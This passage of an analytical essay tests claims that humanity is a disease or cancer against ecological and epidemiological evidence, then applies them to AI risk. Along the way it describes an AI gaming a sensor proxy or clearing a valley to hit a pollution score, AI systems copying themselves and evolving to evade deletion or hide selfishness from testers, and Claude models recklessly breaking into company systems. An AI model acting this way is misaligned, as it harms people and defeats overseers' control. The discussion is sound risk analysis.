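The British scientist James Lovelock took longer to accept the idea. In the 1970s he proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings act together like a single organism that keeps the planet fit for life. This naturally raised the question of whether the organism could fall ill. MacDougall quotes Lovelock as saying in 1988 that "People are not in any way like a tumor", but in 1991 that humans "behave in some ways like a pathogenic micro-organism" or like tumour cells. By 2009 he was calling humanity "Earth's infection".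 In *Die, Humans! Is Mother Nature Sick of Us?*, Britt quotes Lovelock's name for the illness, "polyanthroponemia", in which humans "overpopulate until they do more harm than good".

Warren Hern, a physician in Colorado, goes further and compares humanity to a cancer. While studying the growth of cities in 1969, he noticed that maps of them looked like the tumours he had seen as a medical student. In *Cities as Cancer*, Hern (2011) lists four features he thinks humanity shares with a cancer.

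| Feature of a cancer | What Hern sees in humanity |
|---|---|
| Rapid, uncontrolled growth | The growth of the world's population |
| Invasion and destruction of nearby tissue | The destruction of ecosystems around settlements |
| Metastasis, or spread to distant parts of the body | The colonisation of distant places |
| De-differentiation, in which cells lose their distinctive form | Communities that look and work more and more alike |

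"This is not an analogy," he writes. "It is a diagnosis."

Agent Smith's speech has the clearest structure of these versions:

1. Every other mammal instinctively reaches an equilibrium with its surroundings.
2. Humans multiply until they have used up every natural resource, and then have to spread somewhere else.
3. The only other organism that does this is a virus.
4. So humans are a disease.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the premises were true, because two things can spread in the same way without being the same kind of thing. A rumour can spread through a school much as flu does, but it isn't a disease. The premises are also wrong, some more than others.

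### Reindeer without predators

In August 1944, the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea as emergency food for 19 men at a navigation station. The men left before shooting any. The reindeer had mats of lichen four inches thick to themselves and no predators, according to the UAF Geophysical Institute's *When Reindeer Paradise Turned to Purgatory*.

| Year | Reindeer on the island |
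|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 |
| 1957 | 1,350 |
| 1963 | 6,000 |
| 1966 | 42 |

The last 42 were 41 females and a male with abnormal antlers that probably couldn't breed. By the 1980s there were none.

David Klein, the biologist who counted the reindeer on St. Matthew Island, concluded that thousands had starved in the winter of 1963–64, when heavy snow and cold followed years of overgrazing. Miller, Barry and Calvert attribute the deaths almost entirely to the weather in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*. Klein had reported that the number of calves per hundred cows fell from 75 to 60, but they say the higher figure came from an unrepresentative sample and that both should be about 60. They also argue that a food shortage would have reduced the herd over several years instead of killing 99 percent of it in one winter.

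The reindeer didn't settle into an equilibrium, whoever is right about the crash. The herd grew by about 32 percent a year for 19 years, and Miller, Barry and Calvert accept that its heavy grazing of the lichen would soon have caused trouble. Klein and Shulski (2009), in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*, found that in 2005 the island still had only 12 percent as much lichen as similar ground on a neighbouring island that the reindeer had never reached, partly because the climate had become warmer and drier.

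This case is unusual because people put the reindeer there, but it is enough to refute a claim about every mammal. It also suggests that most mammals don't overrun their surroundings because predators, disease, hunger and bad weather usually stop them. An instinct for balance isn't needed to explain it.

### Fewer births and longer lives

Human numbers have also grown very fast, but the growth is slowing. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the current edition, estimates that women now have an average of 2.25 children, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size in the long run, and more than half of all countries are already below that. The UN expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and then to fall slightly by 2100. That is an increase of about a quarter in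 60 years, which is less than the reindeer herd grew in an average year.

Most of the remaining population growth is due to earlier generations having had many children. As a result, there are now many young adults, who will have a lot of children between them even if each couple has only two. The UN attributes 79 percent of the increase up to 2054 to this effect.

The peak may come sooner. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. In August 2026 the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author projected that the world population would peak in 2056 at only 9 billion, as Red Star News (红星新闻) reports in *新研究* (2026). They also found that fertility was falling in poor countries as well as rich ones.

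In *How many times has the human population doubled?*, Hern (1999) observed that a tumour kills its host after 37 to 40 doublings, and calculated that the human population would reach that range in 200 to 400 years at the growth rates of the time. Counting from a single individual, 8.2 billion people is about 33 doublings, and 37 doublings would be 137 billion people. The UN projects that the population will peak after only about a third of another doubling, so on present trends it will never get close to 37.

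The way human population growth is ending also counts against the comparison. The reindeer stopped increasing because they died, whereas human births are falling while people live longer. Life expectancy has risen by 8.4 years since 1995. Some pessimists about AI cite contraception as evidence that people don't pursue what evolution selected them for, but it is also a reason to think that people are unlike viruses.

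None of this proves that people are looking after the planet. Couples rarely have small families to protect the ecosystem, and a smaller population can do more damage if each person uses more. Hern's 1999 paper also counted doublings of energy consumption, and he expected the number of doublings to pass 37 early this century. Agent Smith's claim is therefore weaker for population growth than for consumption.

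### Why some viruses become milder

The environmental activist Paul Watson made a similar claim in 2007, which The Teeming Brain quotes: "A virus kills its host and that is exactly what we are doing". But many viruses don't kill their hosts, and nearly everyone survives a cold. Biologists call the harm a pathogen does to its host its virulence, and they have a standard way to work out how much virulence evolution will favour.

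The calculation starts with R<sub>0</sub>, the average number of hosts that one infected host would infect if all the others were susceptible. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, explain the formula for a simple epidemic, which in common notation is

R<sub>0</sub> = βS / (μ + α + γ).

- **β** is the transmission rate: how often an infected host meets a given susceptible one, times the chance of passing on the infection when they meet.
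- **S** is the density of susceptible hosts.
- **μ** is the rate at which hosts die of other causes.
- **α** is the extra death rate due to the infection, which is the measure of virulence.
- **γ** is the rate at which infected hosts recover.

The numerator, βS, is the number of new infections that one host causes per day. The average number of days the host stays infectious is 1 divided by the denominator.

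A virus that multiplies faster inside its host is usually both easier to catch and more likely to kill. If each of these quantities could change on its own, the most successful virus would spread easily and never hurt anyone. A virus that multiplies too slowly may spread poorly and give the immune system time to clear it. The table compares three invented strains, with all rates per day.

| Strain | βS | μ | α | γ | Days infectious | R<sub>0</sub> | Hosts the virus kills |
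|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Intermediate | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 20 | 4 | 60% |
| Severe | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.005 | 10 | 3 | 85% |

The severe strain spreads fastest each day but kills its hosts too soon. The intermediate strain infects the most hosts overall, so it should replace the other two, although it still kills more than half of the animals that catch it.

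In 1950, scientists released the myxoma virus in Australia to control European rabbits, and within months it had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of them. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* (Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues, 2012) reports that the original strain killed about 99.8 percent of infected rabbits. Within two years, slightly milder strains had become dominant, and for the next 30 years most strains killed between 70 and 95 percent of infected laboratory rabbits. Rabbits with these strains lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others. The mildest strains spread less well because rabbits quickly fought them off. A separate release in France in 1952 had much the same result.

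Wild rabbits evolved resistance to the myxoma virus, which then evolved ways around it instead of continuing to get milder. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) note in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* that some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had. In *Darwin review*, Gupta (2024) rejects the popular belief that pathogens always evolve towards mildness, since a change that makes a virus more harmful may also help it spread.

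Cressler and colleagues found surprisingly few experiments that directly demonstrate the trade-off the theory proposes. However, there is strong evidence for one of its predictions, that parasites become milder when they pass mainly from parent to offspring, because they then depend on the host surviving to breed.

A virus does not always destroy its host. Milder strains of myxoma replaced deadlier ones because there were millions of rabbits to infect. But humans have only one planet, so no competition between planets could favour gentler inhabitants. Cancer is the better comparison in this respect. A tumour normally dies with its patient, and until then the cells that multiply fastest tend to take over, even if this shortens the patient's life. To limit the damage they do, humans have to foresee it, which neither a virus nor a tumour can do.

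### Great harm without a mind

Viruses have no intelligence. They don't predict, plan or want anything. The first strain of myxoma was more severe than its successors, but the difference had nothing to do with intent. If humans and viruses do behave alike, intelligence can't explain the similarity, because only humans have it.

Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis and give off oxygen as waste, changed the atmosphere of the entire planet without being able to think. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air, which had previously contained almost none. It was poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time, although nobody knows how many it killed. The oxygen also made it possible for animals to evolve.

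These cases don't show that intelligence is harmless. Humans needed intelligence to invent ploughs, ships and engines, which gave them the power to do far more damage than any other large animal. But farmers who clear a forest usually want the land and have nothing against the birds. Like the builder who puts a house on an ants' nest, they do harm through indifference or by mistake. Human history is therefore good evidence that a capable species can do great harm while pursuing ordinary goals, but not that intelligence makes anyone want to do harm.

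### What the cancer diagnosis gets right

Mathematical Oncology, a website about mathematical models of cancer, presents the best case for comparing humans to a disease. Cancer begins when cells escape the controls that limit their growth. Humans similarly escaped some of the limits set by wild food when they began farming about 10,000 years ago. Both then spread, take over resources and damage what supports them. Both also keep finding new ways to grow, cancers through mutations and humans through technology. MacDougall adds that healthy cells in a laboratory dish stop dividing when they touch their neighbours, while cancer cells pile up, much as people do in crowded cities. He cites estimates that humans have occupied or altered between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the Earth's land.

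Hern relies heavily on the shape of cities. Geographers and cancer specialists both measure fractal dimension, which is roughly how intricate an outline is. More malignant tumours often have a higher fractal dimension, and Hern reports that the fractal dimension of cities has risen over the past thousand years. This is weak evidence of malignancy, because coastlines and lightning also have intricate outlines.

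The cancer diagnosis also assumes that the Earth is like a patient who could die. MacDougall quotes the law professor Christopher Stone, who objects that the parts of the Earth don't depend on one another as closely as the organs of a body do. Even Frank Forencich, who finds the parallels astonishing, admits that "we can't kill the host" and expects civilisation to collapse first. The Independent's *Life on Earth doesn't need us* calls the notion that humans could destroy all life ludicrous, since bacteria thrive even in the water tanks of nuclear power plants. Hern concedes that humans may not kill the biosphere entirely, but expects the changes to be terminal for us and many other organisms. That warning about how humans live could be true whether or not humanity is a cancer.

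Doctors can also give a prognosis for a tumour because they have seen what happened to many earlier patients, but we have no other planets with humans on them from which to predict Earth's future. The largest difference, which Hern himself mentions in the ScheerPost interview *Humans Are a Metastasizing Cancer Terminating Life on the Planet* (2023), is that people can think and "can decide not to be a cancer". Governments made one such decision in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

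### Who gets the blame

Every cancerous cell in a tumour is part of the disease, so comparing humanity to a cancer makes a subsistence farmer as guilty as the owner of an oil company. The comparison can even put more blame on people who do less harm. If rapid growth is the main symptom, the worst cases are countries such as Niger and Somalia, whose populations the UN expects to double between 2024 and 2054. Yet the average person in Niger is responsible for less than a fiftieth as much carbon dioxide as the average American.

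MacDougall avoids some of this by making an exception for early hunter-gatherers, who he says limited their numbers to suit their food supply, "like normal cells in a healthy body". This may be too flattering, since he also says that they later overhunted large game. But if he is even partly right, the trouble doesn't come from human intelligence as such, because those people were presumably about as clever as people are now but lived differently.

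The comparison also suggests a cruel remedy, which is to remove people without their consent, as surgeons remove tumours. Agent Smith tells his prisoner that humans are a plague and that machines are "the cure". In 1992 the physician Jerold Lowenstein wrote that, from the point of view of Gaia, "the main disease to be eliminated is us", as MacDougall reports. In 1987 a columnist writing as Miss Ann Thropy in the newspaper of the radical environmental group Earth First! had welcomed AIDS as a way to reduce the population. The Nazis had also made murder sound like hygiene by calling Jews parasites and bacilli.

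It would be unfair to blame Hern for any of this. When he presented his hypothesis at a United Nations population conference in Cairo in 1994, it was a member of the audience who asked him, "Are you ready to die?" Misusing a comparison doesn't make it false, either. But people who call humanity a disease should expect others to look for a cure. Gregg and Hern hoped instead that people would restrain themselves, which doesn't fit the comparison, because no one treats a cancer that way.

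## What would the disease comparison show about AI?

People who compare AI with a disease may be making any of three arguments. Some argue that intelligence made humans destructive and will do the same to AI. Others argue that AI will judge humanity to be a disease and remove it, as Agent Smith proposes in *The Matrix*. A few argue that AI itself could spread like a pathogen. These arguments rely on different facts, so refuting one does not refute the others.

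### Intelligence made humans destructive

The argument from human history goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans are the most intelligent animals and do the most damage.
2. Their intelligence made them destructive.
3. Intelligence would have the same effect on a machine.
4. So a highly intelligent AI would be destructive.

The second step is the weakest, because it is ambiguous. Intelligence may have given humans only the power to do damage, or it may also have given them the aims that lead to it. There is good evidence that it gave them the power. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that humans are not especially strong, fast or sturdy, yet humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of the total weight of mammals. They credit this to intelligence, especially collective intelligence. But they trace selfishness and the hunger for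 dominance to natural selection, which also produces these traits in much less intelligent animals. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals so that the mothers will mate again sooner. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gives this example in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and cites an estimate that these killings account for a quarter of cub deaths.

A single species can't show which explanation is right. Let *A* be the hypothesis that intelligence produces destructive aims, *B* the hypothesis that evolution supplies the aims and intelligence only the power, and *E* the observation that humans are destructive. Then

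P(*A*|*E*) / P(*B*|*E*) = [P(*E*|*A*) / P(*E*|*B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

Both hypotheses predict *E* about equally well, so the first bracketed fraction is close to 1 and *E* barely changes the odds between them. Studying more humans would not help much, because they all share the same evolutionary history. We would need to observe something intelligent that did not evolve by natural selection.

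Chess computers are one candidate. Developers have made them cleverer for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, but they are no harder to control, as Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). This is weak evidence about superintelligence, since a chess computer can only play chess. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems are more relevant because they are much more general. Anthropic found that they recklessly pursued a task people had given them, but found no sign of a further goal.

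If intelligence supplies only power, greater intelligence would make an AI with a harmful goal more dangerous, but we would need some other reason to expect it to have that goal. The argument that AI could displace humans as humans displaced other species depends less than the disease comparison on intelligence leading to harmful goals, because it is mainly about power.

### AI will judge humanity to be a disease

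Agent Smith's version has different premises:

1. A superintelligence would know how much damage humans do to other living things.
2. It would value the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth, above people.
3. It would find that removing people was the best way to protect the biosphere.
4. It would be able to remove them.
5. So it would remove them.

The first premise is easy to accept, but an AI that knows about the damage need not judge humanity to be a disease. Two neighbours can agree on every fact about dandelions while one digs them up as weeds and the other grows them for salad. Similarly, an AI could know everything about deforestation without wanting to protect forests, or want to protect them without wanting to hurt anyone.

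The argument therefore depends on the second premise. The orthogonality thesis implies that an AI could value the biosphere above people, but also that an equally intelligent AI could sacrifice every forest for people's sake. It gives no reason to expect one over the other. Any such reason would have to come from how AI is trained, but developers have no obvious motive to reward hostility to humanity, and most of the human writing used in training puts people first.

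AI models' training data presumably includes Agent Smith's speech and Hern's diagnosis of humanity as a cancer, so the models could repeat either one. Boudry cites Séb Krier, who works on AI at Google, as saying that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write. If a chatbot calls humanity a plague, that is therefore weak evidence that it has a goal of removing us. It could still do harm if it acted out the part while controlling real equipment.

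The argument that a superintelligence would discover that nature matters more than people depends on three assumptions. Moral realism must be true, the AI must be guaranteed to act on what it discovers, and a particular moral view that most people reject must be correct.

### An environmental goal that leaves people out

More plausibly, someone would give an AI an environmental goal and specify it carelessly. Carlsmith describes the general problem in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a March 2022 talk for Harvard Effective Altruism. Developers often can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, something that usually goes along with it. If a system pursues the proxy hard enough, it can achieve the proxy without achieving what the developers want. For example, a person's rating of ten out of ten normally indicates good work, but a very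 capable system could get the same rating by deceiving the person, or even by seizing their arm and pressing the button.

Suppose a government asks an AI to clean up a river. The AI scores each plan by the percentage reduction in nitrate, a pollutant from fertiliser and sewage, at a measuring station.

| Plan | Reduction in nitrate at the station | People who lose their homes |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe clean water past the sensor | 99% | 0 |
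| Clear all farms and towns from the valley | 95% | 40,000 |
| Treat the sewage and pay farmers to use less fertiliser | 60% | 0 |

The AI pipes clean water past the sensor. If the government prevents this by putting sensors along the whole river, the AI clears the valley. Suppose the government then subtracts one point for every thousand people who lose their homes. Clearing the valley now scores 95 − 40 = 55, so the AI treats the sewage instead. But if the penalty were only half a point, clearing the valley would score 75 and the AI would choose it. A goal that counts harm to people can therefore still lead the AI to harm them if it gives that harm too little weight.

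This AI would clear the valley out of indifference, as a builder might destroy an ants' nest, and not because it thought of people as a disease. Boudry retells Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water but forgets the spell that stops it. The broom has no opinion of the apprentice, but it keeps fetching water and floods the house.

Present language models could easily explain why nobody would want the valley cleared, and an AI would need a great deal of power to clear it, so such a disaster seems unlikely now. But a model that can explain what people want may still pursue the score. Carlsmith suggests that a system would be less dangerous, but also less useful for long tasks, if its goals covered only, say, the next five minutes. This is a particular problem for environmental work because rivers and forests take years to recover.

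### AI as something that spreads

In the remaining version, AI is the pathogen:

1. People, or AI systems themselves, can copy an AI system onto other computers.
2. Once enough copies are outside anyone's control, nobody can reliably find and delete them all.
3. Some of the copies do harm.
4. Copies that are better at avoiding deletion last longer and leave more copies.
5. So an AI that escaped could do lasting harm, and attempts to remove it could make it harder to remove.

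None of these premises is that AI is intelligent or malicious. The video maker CGP Grey, quoted in *AI as a powerful meme, via CGP Grey*, prefers to compare AI with biological weapons for this reason. People would contain a laboratory-made strain of smallpox without first asking whether it can think.

Carlsmith's often quoted comparison of AI with "an engineered virus" comes from the 2022 talk. He was explaining why AI might be harder to make safe than aeroplanes, and one reason he gave was that mistakes could do more harm. Unlike a crashed plane, an escaped virus becomes harder to contain over time. He thought no existing laboratory was secure enough to hold a virus that would kill everyone if it escaped, and that the same might be true of some AI systems.

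The remark is therefore about how safe a system must be before anyone builds or releases it. Carlsmith's main worry in the talk is that an AI with the wrong goals might try to spread and to stop people from cleaning it up. Radioactive contamination spreads, he says, but it isn't trying to do either of these things. A virus isn't trying to do them either, so the comparison leaves out the part of the danger that depends on intelligence.

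How easily AI could spread depends on the system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't take the copies back. But the largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive chips, so they are harder to hide than a computer virus of a few megabytes. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission. This makes the first premise more plausible, but it doesn't show that the copies could survive for long outside anyone's control.

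### Selection among AI systems

The fourth premise describes natural selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's essay, argues that people who fear AI pay too little attention to natural selection. It has certainly produced selfish and aggressive creatures, whereas the argument from instrumental convergence relies on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation connect.

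Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AI because AI development meets three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- **Variation.** AI systems differ, for example in their goals, their skills and the rules they follow.
- **Retention.** New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers modify old models, reuse their training data or imitate competitors.
- **Differential fitness.** Some kinds of system spread more than others, because more people use and copy them or because they are harder to switch off.

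These conditions don't mention genes. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies closely resemble their originals, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄.

Here *z* measures the trait in each system, *w* is the number of copies the system leaves, and a bar means an average. If systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, the covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive and the trait becomes more common, whether or not any system wants to be copied.

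In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Suppose 1 percent of agents are the second kind, and companies make 10 percent more copies of each one than of each law-abiding agent. The table shows how common the second kind becomes if testers find and withdraw some of them in every generation before anyone copies them.

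| Law-breaking agents withdrawn per generation | Share after 25 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 54% | 99% |
| 5 percent | 3% | 8% | 45% |
| 20 percent | 0.04% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Without testing, a small advantage is enough for law-breaking agents to take over, although nobody intended this. If testers withdraw more than about 9 percent of the law-breaking agents per generation, the advantage disappears and they die out.

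Hendrycks expects competition to weaken such checks. He argues that it has already led developers to give up safety for performance. For example, engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they understand much less about how today's trained networks reach their answers. He also expects AI generations to become very short, perhaps minutes long.

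### Dogs, aeroplanes and poisonous potatoes

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this doesn't make selfish AI likely, since dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so in many breeds more aggressive dogs have tended to have fewer offspring. When Lewontin's conditions are met, some traits will spread, but the conditions don't determine which ones. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

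They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, present AI is domesticated. People decided which systems to develop and release, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Competition between companies doesn't change this, and it can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and flying has become much safer, with help from regulators.

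This is a convincing reply to the claim that competition alone will produce selfish AI. But Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could develop AI to be as lethal as possible. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI is harder to regulate than aeroplanes because it has so many uses and its workings are so obscure. Potato breeders once faced a similar problem when they chose plants without understanding genes, and some of their new varieties turned out to be poisonous.

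Domestication works only if people can detect the traits they want to remove. Müller and colleagues object that developers can test an AI's behaviour but can't fully inspect what produces it, so they may miss rare disasters. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. An AI that understood how people were choosing between systems might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this can't explain where the selfishness came from, since the AI must already be selfish to want to hide it. They are right about the origin, but a harmful trait could arise by accident in training, and selection would then favour the systems that hid it best.

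### What happens if AI goes feral

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, began this exchange with Boudry in 2026. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Tierra, an example of the second kind, is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. According to Boudry, parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites. This is good evidence that harmful behaviour can evolve in software without intelligence or malice, though Tierra's programs were confined to the simulation.

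They also argue that AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. In a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, agents rewrite their own code to produce new agents. Boudry replies that people still choose the coding tests that decide which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues add that thousands of people can modify a model once its weights are public. Boudry compares these people to medieval farmers, who bred crops without any central plan. The comparison is fair as long as people choose what to copy, but it no longer applies if the systems copy themselves.

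Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous. Boudry even thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. Attempts to delete it would favour the copies best at avoiding deletion, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a worldwide catastrophe.

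In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry supports this forecast by noting that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly. The myxoma virus became milder because it spread better when rabbits lived longer, but a feral AI would need working computers, not healthy people. Selection would therefore protect people only as long as the computers depended on them. The record of computer viruses is better evidence, but a feral AI might be able to plan, which computer viruses can't do.

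Domesticated AI spreads only if people choose to copy it, so it is more like the parasites that pass from parent to offspring, which tend to become milder. Whether AI behaves more like a parasite or a partner may therefore depend largely on who controls its copying. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a speculative proposal that humans and AI could one day become so close that they function as a single evolutionary individual, like the two microbes that merged to form the first complex cells.

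Of the three arguments, only the one about spreading gives a good reason for concern without assuming anything about an AI's goals. It shows why containing AI beforehand could be much easier than removing it after an escape, though not that an escape is likely or would end in extinction. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, but he doubts Müller and colleagues' general appeal to precaution. He thinks excessive caution about nuclear power has caused deaths and a ban on a genetically modified rice has led to blindness and stunted growth. Regulators would also need to know which systems to restrict. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose testing what the model can do and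 also assessing whether the AI system, together with the software around it, has become capable of evolving.

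## Does the human treatment of other species predict how AI would treat humans?

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends largely on what people do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks humans could end up in a similar position. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. If people build superhumanly intelligent machines, he argues, they will have to keep power forever over something more powerful than themselves. He called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that the ancestors of gorillas "created (accidentally, to be sure) the genetic lineage leading to modern humans" (quoted in Hemphill's review).

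Unlike the disease comparison, the comparison with how humans treat other species doesn't assume that intelligence makes anyone destructive. Russell expects the trouble to come from people giving machines badly specified objectives.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, turns the same idea into what he calls the second species argument. He thinks there is a significant chance that all four of its premises will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

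1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident in premise 1, followed by 4, 3 and 2, assuming each time that the earlier premises are true. If someone gave premises 1 to 4 probabilities of 95, 60, 70 and 80 percent on the same basis, the chance that all four held would be about 32 percent. A person can therefore find every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely.

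Human history is stronger evidence for premise 4 than for the other premises, because it shows a more intelligent species gaining control over others. Ngo points out that humans succeeded partly through their "relentless drive to survive and thrive", which an AI might not share. He also worries that his arguments about AI goals rely too much on treating machines like people, though he sees no clear way to avoid this.

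In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls this kind of argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so a gap in intelligence isn't enough to give one species control over another. Humans don't fully control other species. It is also unclear how much of humans' power comes from intelligence, since a lone human who had learned nothing from others would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places.

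Carlsmith's main objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can steer much of how they build AI. He leaves open whether they will steer it well enough. His own case for concern uses an argument with six premises. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent in 2021 and above 10 percent a year later.

### What happened to the other species

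*Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) uses the records of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which list 989 species as extinct, about 0.6 percent of the 163,022 species assessed. The paper also counts 102 genera, or groups of closely related species, that have died out since 1500. Of these, 76 percent lived only on islands, and the losses were fastest more than a century ago.

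Many extinctions are missing from these records. Biologists have assessed species from only 3 percent of the genera of arthropods, the group that includes insects. *Circling the drain*, which takes a much more alarmed view, notes that small invertebrates have undoubtedly disappeared without anyone recording it. The count also leaves out species that are close to extinction. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) calculate that about 47 percent of living mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms are threatened.

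The worst losses among large animals came much earlier. Svenning and colleagues count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that lived at some point in roughly the last 129,000 years. Only 11 were left a thousand years ago. The dates of the losses vary widely by place.

| Place | When large animals disappeared |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | Mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |
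| North and South America | From 20,000–15,000 years ago, with some surviving until 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| The Antilles | About 4,000 years ago |
| New Caledonia | About 3,000 years ago |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago |

According to Svenning and colleagues, the largest animals consistently disappear after people arrive in a place or begin to use it more intensively. The clearest case is New Zealand, where Polynesians settled in about the thirteenth century and the moas, giant flightless birds, were extinct within a few generations.

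Researchers still disagree about how much climate contributed to these extinctions. Svenning and colleagues think it contributed very little, because earlier ice ages brought equally severe changes without killing off large animals in particular. Relatives of the elephant lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and died out there only around the end of the last ice age. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman et al., 2023) used the genomes of 139 surviving species to estimate their past numbers, and found that 91 percent had declined, at times that match the spread of humans better than changes in climate.

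The evidence from North America is more mixed. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) estimated past populations from the number of radiocarbon dates for each period, and linked three of the extinctions to hunting and five to climate. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) analysed the same data with a different statistical method and found a link with climate but none with human numbers. Critics objected that nobody has an accurate measure of population for the period, and Stewart and colleagues replied in 2022. The review *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) still describes an extensive debate about the two causes.

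The worldwide pattern is good evidence that people were a major cause of the extinctions, even if climate mattered more for some species. The lack of a correlation between extinctions and human population size is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because a few hunters can wipe out animals that breed slowly. If a herd of 100,000 could grow by 2 percent a year but hunters kill 3 percent, it shrinks by 1 percent a year. Hardly anyone would notice the decline, but after a thousand years only about four animals would be left.

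### Hunters, farmers and stowaways

Hunters like these want meat and don't want to exterminate the herd. Most other harm people have done to animals didn't involve malice either. Wiens and Saban report that invasive species are the main cause of extinctions on islands, while overhunting and habitat loss are at least as important on the mainland. Sailors seldom meant to let rats ashore, and knew little about what rats would do to ground-nesting birds. Svenning and colleagues mention that the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, disappeared from mainland Australia around the time people introduced the dingo.

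Farmers who clear a forest do harm more knowingly, out of indifference to what lives there. *Circling the drain* cites an estimate that the mass of vegetation on land has roughly halved since farming began.

Some people have hated particular animals, such as wolves, and tried to exterminate them, but many wolf hunters mainly wanted to protect their sheep. The history of extinction therefore supports Hawking's point that competence can do great harm without malice.

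### Cattle, dogs and the return of the wolf

Some animals have benefited greatly from humans, at least in numbers. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) compares mammals by biomass, the total weight of all animals of a given kind.

| Group | Share of the weight of all mammals |
|---|---|
| Humans | 36% |
| Livestock and pets | 59% |
| Wild mammals on land | 2% |
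| Wild mammals at sea | 3% |

These figures update a well-known 2018 estimate by Bar-On and colleagues, which gave similar results. Cattle alone make up 38 percent of the total. The world's dogs, which may number as many as a billion, weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

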